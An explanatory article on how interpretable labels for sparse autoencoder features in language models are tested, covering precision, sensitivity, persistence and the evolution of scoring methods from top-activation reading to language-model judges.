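# Measuring whether sparse autoencoder features respond only to relevant content, and for how long

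## What a feature is, and what selectivity and persistence mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts people can interpret, called features. A large SAE has millions of features. A typical feature has a short label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", which a person or another language model wrote after looking at text on which the feature was active. People who use features to study or monitor a language model rely on these labels, so the labels need to be tested. A feature may also respond to unrelated text, fail to respond to much of the text that fits its label, or respond to a word or two and then stop while the subject continues.

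### From text to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. The list has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small open model common in this research, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually works on the hidden states of a single layer or on the output of one component within the layer.

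Individual neurons make poor units of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because no single description fits it. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The paper also shows that a polysemantic neuron can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose that one on/off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct answer. If it fires only in context A, the model must split its prediction among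 three answers in the other three contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two answers, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in both contexts, even though it is harder to interpret.

An SAE looks for the combinations instead. Write **x** for the hidden state of one token. For each feature *i*, the encoder computes an activation:

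$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so an activation is never negative. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ, called the feature's decoder direction, is the direction in the model's hidden space along which the feature contributes, and the activation sets the size of the contribution. In a plain-language account of the method, Anthropic says that neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and features combine into internal states as words combine into sentences.

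The number of features *m* is the dictionary width, and it greatly exceeds the number of entries in **x**. An SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M has about 21 features for every entry. With so many directions available, there are endless ways to add up to the same hidden state, and most of them would use a great many features at once. Training therefore includes a sparsity constraint. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE minimises the average of

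$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes feature activations. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

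Other designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a dozen variants. The usual measure of sparsity for all of them is L0, the average number of features active per input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each one fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

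The features were also largely distinct from the model's neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from the 1-million-feature SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. None of this guarantees that a feature corresponds to a concept, because the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and contains no term for meaning. How well a feature matches its label has to be measured after training.

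### Four outcomes and three rates

One can treat a labelled feature as a detector that fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. Each token then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the feature fires and whether the concept in its label is present.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | hit | false alarm |
| **Feature silent** | miss | correct silence |

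Three rates follow from the counts:

- **Precision** = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present.
- **False-positive rate** = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences), the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires.
- **Sensitivity** = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires. Many papers call it recall.

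The first two rates measure selectivity, which means firing on the concept and staying silent on everything else. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which is precision. In medicine and statistics, however, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate. Precision and specificity in this statistical sense can differ enormously for the same feature because most concepts are rare.

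Suppose a concept is present on 1 token in 1,000 and a feature has a sensitivity of 0.9. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 900 of the 1,000 that carry the concept. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also fires on 999 of the other 999,000, so its precision is 900 ÷ 1,899, or about 47%. If the rate is 1%, it fires on 9,990 of them and its precision falls to about 8%. Its specificity in the medical sense is then 99%, but about eleven of every twelve tokens it fires on don't carry the concept. A precision of 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

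The general relation, with π for the share of inputs that carry the concept (the base rate), *s* for sensitivity and *r* for the false-positive rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + r(1-\pi)}$$

Precision therefore depends on both the feature and the text used to test it. If a researcher tests the feature with the 1% false-positive rate on a set in which half the examples contain the concept, its precision is 98.9%. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they still depend on which examples of the concept and which kinds of unrelated text the test includes.

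Real features can be far more selective than the ones in this example. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to verify because the script has its own range of characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. These figures imply that the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other, and that its false-positive rate was at most about 0.03%, whatever its sensitivity.

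The 81% is an average over all activation strengths. Only 25% of tokens were Arabic where the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Raising the threshold therefore increases precision but causes more misses, so a precision figure means little without its threshold. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations are irrelevant to the bridge. These claims can both be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones.

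Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a researcher can collect text on which the feature fires and check it for the concept. To estimate sensitivity, the researcher needs examples of the concept that were chosen without looking at the feature. Templeton and colleagues report having more difficulty measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label suggests.

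### Three meanings of persistence

Researchers use "persistence", "stability" and "consistency" for at least three things: how long a feature stays active within one text, whether it is active again in another passage with the same content, and whether a newly trained SAE also contains it.

Persistence can mean that a feature stays active along one text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this meaning with the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." A feature for discussion of plant biology should be active throughout the sentence, while a feature for plural nouns should fire on "plants" and then stop. Whether persistence is desirable therefore depends on the feature's label, and a feature that kept firing after the text had moved on to another subject would be producing false alarms.

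When a feature does not fire on a later token, the model may still carry the information. A standard SAE encodes each token on its own, without using which features fired earlier. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature fires, the hidden states that follow remain more aligned than usual with its decoder direction, for a length of time that varies widely between features. This alignment can stay elevated after the activation has returned to zero, so how long a feature appears to persist depends on which of the two one measures.

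Sensitivity also depends on whether we count passages or tokens. If the feature fires on 10 tokens of a 200-token passage about plant biology, the passage counts as a hit, but the token-level sensitivity is 5%. When a label names a subject, the tokens in a passage on that subject where the feature doesn't fire count against both its persistence and its token-level sensitivity.

One test is whether a feature that fires on one passage also fires on another with the same meaning or subject. Bhalla and colleagues use exam questions to separate these relations from persistence along one text. Tokens from the same question share a context, while tokens from different questions on, say, a professional medicine exam share only a subject.

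Paraphrases allow a tighter comparison. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took features that were active on a source text and measured how often they were still active on rewordings of it. The paper calls this probability sensitivity, but it doesn't count examples of the concept that the feature missed, because the feature must already have fired on the source text. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the most common features almost always stayed active after the rewording. Rarer features stayed active 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 features, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 features and a larger budget *k*.

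Huang and colleagues varied width and budget separately and found that survival depended mainly on the budget. Averaged over three widths, survival among the rarer features fell from 64.5% at *k* = 32 to 49.7% at *k* = 128, while changing the width shifted it by only about two percentage points. They attribute this to the way a TopK SAE ranks features against one another, so that a feature just above the cutoff can lose its place when other features' scores move slightly, even if its own evidence is intact. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on 0.6%.

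In this study, a "rare" feature is one active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which is more often than the Arabic feature, and the averages exclude anything rarer. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that some features track wording rather than meaning. Those features should stop activating when the wording changes.

Retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much dictionaries differ in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique counterpart in another, choosing the pairing that made the vectors as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7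 (cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical). Two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features recur more consistently across runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated for each feature the probability that a close match appears in another run. The mean was about 0.75. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few lay in between. The two studies probably differ more because of their models and SAEs than because of the rule for pairing features, since both teams tried an alternative rule and saw little change. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap declines as dictionaries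 get wider, and that some older designs overlap more than TopK. *Position* (2025), which urges the field to prioritise consistency, also argues that careful choices of architecture and training can make features highly consistent.

A feature that fails to recur is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of the hidden space in every run, but each SAE divides that region differently. A good label also doesn't show that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automated test scored its explanation 0.865 out of 1, yet its closest match in the other SAE was an unrelated feature. Findings about the selectivity of such a feature apply to one trained SAE, and someone who trains another may find no comparable feature.

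### Why a label needs both selectivity and sensitivity

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature labelled "harmful requests". The label looks right because every text the feature fires on contains a harmful request, but those texts can't show which harmful requests it misses. If it fires on requests for help with weapons but not with fraud, its precision could still be perfect. A researcher who traced the feature's effects inside the model would learn how the model handles requests about weapons, but might publish the result as an account of how it handles harmful requests in general.

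The risk is more immediate for anyone who takes the feature not firing as a sign that a request is harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the feature has a sensitivity of 0.9, about 1 in 10,000 of the requests on which it doesn't fire is harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the figure is about 1 in 1,250, only slightly better than the original 1 in 1,000. Precision doesn't measure this risk because it covers only the requests on which the feature fires.

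Sensitivity alone is just as uninformative. A feature that fired on every request would detect all the harmful ones, but its precision would equal the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

Low sensitivity can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The feature may be good but its label too broad, and a narrower label such as "requests about weapons" would describe it accurately. Another feature may cover the missing cases. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a specific feature takes over cases from a general one like this, researchers call it absorption. There may also be no clear boundary, so that the feature fires on some harmful requests but not on others that a reader could not tell apart from them, and rewording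 the label would not help. Tian and colleagues found features of this sort, with high interpretability scores but poor sensitivity.

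## Judging features by their strongest activations, 2021 to 2023

Before researchers had tests for precision or sensitivity, they labelled a neuron or feature by reading the texts that activated it most. They ran a model over a large collection of text, recorded the unit's activation on each token or sentence, and read the ten or twenty examples with the highest activations. If most of these shared a subject, word or grammatical pattern, they used it as the label. The method came from work on image models, where researchers had used it to find neurons that respond to particular objects.

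The top examples are a tiny and unusual sample. A feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 fires about 100,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens, and the top twenty examples make up 0.02% of those firings. A list of the Arabic-script feature's strongest activations would be almost entirely Arabic, yet 19% of the tokens on which it fired were not Arabic. Such a list also omits all the relevant text on which the feature failed to fire. The list depends on the corpus too. If the corpus lacks the text that a unit responds to most, the reader will name the unit after whatever ranks next.

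### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the corpus. BERT is an older Google language model that researchers often use to turn a sentence into a list of numbers. The team treated each of the 768 positions in the final layer of their version as a neuron. They ranked 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

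The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections began with a date and described past events, while those from the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

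Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top activations or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but in only 14% of the random sets. However, a neuron's pattern tended to change with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that ranked highest along random directions in BERT's hidden space. A shared pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for a concept, because random directions produce one about as often.

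Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy such separate regions of BERT's hidden space that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its position there. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Some unusual sentences also strongly activate many neurons. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, but removing the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

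The study also found some trends that held across sources. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the team divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four sources. That is far above chance for four sources at once, but most of the trends in one source did not carry over to the others.

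These results are for BERT neurons, which have some value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. SAE features could therefore produce the illusion at a quite different rate. But the sampling problem is the same, so the paper's recommendation to check a label on several datasets before trusting it still applies.

### A computable test for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues wanted to check a feature across its whole range of activations, which requires a way to decide whether the concept is present on millions of tokens. They did this with a proxy, a formula that scores a piece of text for the concept without consulting the feature. For a string *s*, the score compares how likely the string is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the training data as a whole:

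$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is easy to compute because Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The formula uses 1 for *P*(Arabic | *s*) if every character in the string is Arabic, and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data, so an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), meaning it is about 770 times as likely in Arabic text as in the data overall. A string that scores above zero counts as Arabic.

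The model often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, which complicates this because neither token is a complete character. For each of these tokens, the team sampled occurrences and used the share that were in Arabic script. Because earlier text can also influence a feature, they scored several strings ending at each token, each with a different starting point, and kept the highest score.

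All the feature's precision figures, including the rise from weak to strong activations, come from this proxy. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most, because in their one-layer model a feature's effect on the next-token prediction grows roughly in proportion to its activation. When they weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. Strong activations may not matter most for other units. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different. Weak activations also matter to anyone who uses a feature as a detector with a threshold of zero, because each one counts as a full detection.

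To assess sensitivity, the team looked at Arabic text on which the feature was silent and also computed the correlation between its activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74. This number mixes sensitivity with precision. If the feature were simply on or off, and the concept rare, the correlation would be close to

$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

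A precision of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74 would then imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. The actual calculation accounted for the strength of each activation, so 0.68 is only a rough estimate. Some of the misses occur because the feature typically fires only on the second token of a two-token character, while another feature fires on the first.

The paper applies similar proxies to three other features. One responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew script, and one to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The DNA proxy treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, all equally likely. It uses at least two tokens at a time because a token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text.

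| Feature | Correlation with proxy | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature may cover the first half of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

A low correlation can result from errors in the proxy. In the examples that Bricken and colleagues display for the DNA feature, nearly all the disagreements occurred on real DNA that the proxy failed to identify. But the feature itself sometimes failed to fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, a gap that bears on persistence.

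Unlike most concepts, these four can be identified almost entirely by the characters in the text. No comparable formula exists for text about fantasy games, an example the paper gives, let alone for harmful requests. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. The results show that an SAE can produce selective features, but not how selective a typical feature is.

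For a broader sample, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. He divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and judged examples from each separately, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if the reader sees only its strongest activations. He gave each interval a score out of 14, based on how specific the interpretation was, how well the examples fitted it, and whether the unit's effect on the model's predictions made sense. The median score was 12 for intervals from features and 0 for those from neurons. Stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, as they had for Arabic. The scoring was slow. It also started from text on which the unit fired, so it could not measure sensitivity.

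### Simulation scoring

A few months earlier, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had avoided this manual work by using GPT-4 both to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score them (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). The method has three steps.

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives text excerpts in which each token appears beside the neuron's activation on it, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
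2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the explanation and new excerpts without their activations, and predicts an activation for every token.
3. **Correlate.** The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *âₜ* and the real ones *aₜ* over all the tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

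A bar marks an average. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. The score does not depend on scale, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1. This score was the first automated interpretability score widely used on language models.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the team published explanations for all 307,200 neurons; over 1,000 of these explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's real activations on them. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it describes a correlation, not the mechanism behind it.

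An explanation's score depends heavily on the excerpts used in the simulation. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top activations and random text. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a sparse feature does not activate on most random text, so the mixture mainly tests whether the explanation distinguishes large activations from zero. When they adapted the method to SAE features, with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4, they used 60 excerpts of nine tokens each. Thirty came from across the activation range and ten were random. The other twenty contained the feature's top tokens in different contexts, where the feature might not fire. An explanation such as "the word *the*" would then score lower if the feature responded to "the" only in writing about machine learning.

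Even this selection contains far more firings than ordinary text does. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for that by weighting each excerpt by how often its kind occurs in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then went to random text where the feature did not fire, and many scores fell close to zero. When a concept is this rare, a few wrong predictions that the feature will fire outweigh many correct ones, which is also why a small false-positive rate can give a feature low precision.

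Another weakness emerged from a control experiment in which the team shuffled the weights of their language model, destroying what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than features from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and predict. Among the other features, those from the real model scored higher. A high score therefore indicates that a feature is predictable from a short explanation, which can also be true of a trivial feature.

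### Testing explanations for misses and false alarms

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron explanations. They interpreted each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits it and on no other text. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. (This team is separate from the one that ran the 2026 paraphrase experiments.)

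To look for misses, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and write a sentence containing each one. They then checked whether the neuron's activation was above zero anywhere in the phrase. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

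On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that matched their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that activated them matched the explanations. Treating the neuron as the detector gives a sensitivity (recall) of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of what the neuron will do, so they call 0.64 the precision and 0.50 the recall. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. It was zero when they paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contained information about their neurons.

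One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it missed some days that did not follow the word "on" and activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did follow it. The neuron seems to have responded to a grammatical pattern in which days of the week are common. Another had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but responded about as strongly to big or major ones. Among 100 explanations with false alarms, the team found at least six where the neuron activated on the opposite of what the explanation described. More often, the false alarms formed a coherent group unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

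How could these explanations have scored 0.8 or more? The simulation used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If it occurs in a share *p* of all excerpts, the chance of that is

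$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For a number that appears in 1 excerpt out of 1,000, this is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score even though the neuron responds to only half of what the explanation describes. Generating test phrases from the explanation instead would expose the error, because about half of them should contain "2001".

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the original explanations, because OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from weaker activations, which OpenAI did not claim the explanations covered. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the simulation score and F1, but all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow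 would hide most of any relation.

Error rates also depend on how one interprets the explanation. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which can be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English, but SAE research has mostly kept English labels.

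### What remains in use

Most SAE features still get their labels from a version of the explaining step. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers a method called *oai_token-act-pair* that uses OpenAI's 2023 prompts with newer models. This method labeled one feature of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B "various forms of the Arabic script".

Later work has relied less on the simulation step, partly because of its cost. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. From 2024, researchers increasingly used cheaper scores in which a language model judges whether a feature fires on a passage. Later tests of SAE features also used Huang and colleagues' idea of generating text from the explanation to look for misses.

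Some researchers also still read only the top activations, despite the evidence against this practice. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, notes that studies that pay members of the public to rate explanations still typically show raters only the inputs with the highest activations.

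## Grading activations with language-model judges, from 2024

In 2024, researchers began using language models to grade how well passages fit a feature's label. These judges can recognise concepts that no formula could, such as tourist attractions or neuroscience, and are cheap enough to run on thousands of features.

### The relevance rubric

For each feature they examined in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 activations, weak and strong, from the SAE's training text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then graded each passage from 0 to 3 against the feature's description. A 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the passage, and a 3 meant the feature cleanly picked out the text that activated it. The team checked some of the grades by hand and plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation.

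The team used a language model to grade activations for four features, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Passages that activated a feature strongly all fitted its description well, but those that activated it more weakly often did not. The four features are not typical, because the team chose ones with straightforward interpretations to make the automated grading more reliable.

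*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, on the plot for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the median activation has the grade for irrelevant text. The post's author estimated by eye that the label fits only at activation strengths that account for less than 10% of the times the feature fires.

Whether such a feature counts as selective depends on how one averages. In an invented example, a feature's activation range is divided into ten equal intervals. The lowest interval holds 92% of the firings, and 20% of those are on the concept. In each of the other nine intervals, 98% of the firings are on the concept. Averaging the ten intervals equally gives a precision of 90%, while averaging over all firings gives 26%. A commenter under the post proposed weighting each firing by its strength, as Bricken and colleagues had done for Arabic script. This weighting gives about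 52% if firings in the lowest interval average 5% of the maximum activation and the rest average 40%.

Weighting would not help in the case that worried the post's author, where engineers shut down an AI system when its "code error" feature fires too often.

### Detection and fuzzing

The rubric grades only text on which the feature fired. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also use text on which it did not fire. They treat an explanation as a classifier and test whether a judge given only the explanation can tell the two kinds of text apart. They argue that knowing when an SAE feature fires accounts for most of the variation in its activation, because the feature is inactive on almost all text.

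The EleutherAI pipeline first records activations over ten million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes an explanation of the feature. One explanation in the paper describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. That feature fires in passages such as "were forced to retreat" but not in one about frozen pizzas and snacks.

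In detection scoring, the judge reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. For the example above, a judge might have to accept a mark on "retreat" and reject one on "forced".

Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose again that a feature fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, and its explanation is "the word *the*". The explanation does well on fuzzing because the marks on "the" are correct, but badly on detection because almost every passage contains the word, so the judge accepts nearly all of them. An explanation that gives the right subject but the wrong words does well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

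Detection can in principle reveal both false alarms, where the feature fired on a passage the judge rejects, and misses, where the feature did not fire on a passage the judge accepts. But random non-activating passages seldom expose misses, just as random excerpts seldom did in simulation scoring. If a concept appears in 1 passage out of 1,000, a sample of 100 random passages has less than a 10% chance of including it. A high detection score is therefore good evidence of precision but weak evidence of sensitivity. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

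One test of more than 500 features scored each explanation on 100 passages where the feature was silent and 100 where it was active. The active passages were sampled more carefully, with ten from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from only the strongest activations were better at rejecting silent passages but missed many of the weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this trade-off.

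The team also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages, and compared the ratings with the automated scores. These included simulation, the older method of predicting an activation for every token, and a score that needs very little compute, in which a small model ranks passages by their similarity to the explanation.

| Score | What the judge does | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
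|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Checks marked tokens | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | Predicts every activation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | Classifies whole passages | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | Ranks passages by similarity | 0.32 | about $50 |

The costs are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama as the judge for the first three scores.

A feature with a low score can still be meaningful. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6 because no simple description fitted the text on which it fired. But when the researchers activated it artificially, the model produced words related to reputation. A score based on input text could not show this clear effect on the output.

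Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller judge gives lower scores, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in scores. These choices can be as small as one instruction in a prompt. The detection prompt reproduced in the paper first asks which passages contain the feature, then tells the judge to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled". That instruction suits fuzzing rather than detection, which does not mark any tokens.

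Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token excerpts to be too short for features that stay active over long stretches of text, so these scores measure persistence poorly.

### Contrastive and sort tests

If an explanation scores badly, either the feature is incoherent or the explanation describes it poorly. Two tests in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) partly avoid this ambiguity by dropping the written explanation. The judge instead makes a prediction from examples of text on which the feature fires. Anthropic presented the tests as preliminary work.

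The contrastive test starts with a long list of concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm, rotting food and imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible. The test uses features that fire on exactly one sentence of a pair. The judge sees examples of the feature's firings and picks which of the two sentences activated it, so random guessing would be right half the time.

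Anthropic designed this test to catch features that fire on only some of the content their label covers. For example, a "flower" feature may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. If the judge has to choose between those two descriptions, the examples give it no reason to prefer either, and accuracy falls towards 50%. The test can therefore expose some misses, but it never includes cases where the feature should have fired on both sentences and fired on neither.

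In the sort test, the judge reads the strongest examples for two features, then another passage, and decides which feature the passage activates. The judge should do badly on a feature that responds to several unrelated things. If 30% of the feature's passages are unrelated to its strongest examples, the judge has to guess on those, and accuracy is about 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2, or 85%.

The sort test can also reveal features that are hard to tell apart. Anthropic had found clusters of features that seemed to represent the same concept but fired in different contexts, and a judge that cannot separate two such features will score near 50% on them. Random pairs are much easier to separate. A judge needs only a rough idea of either feature to choose between one for cake recipes and one for legal text, so a high score on random pairs doesn't establish that a feature has precise boundaries.

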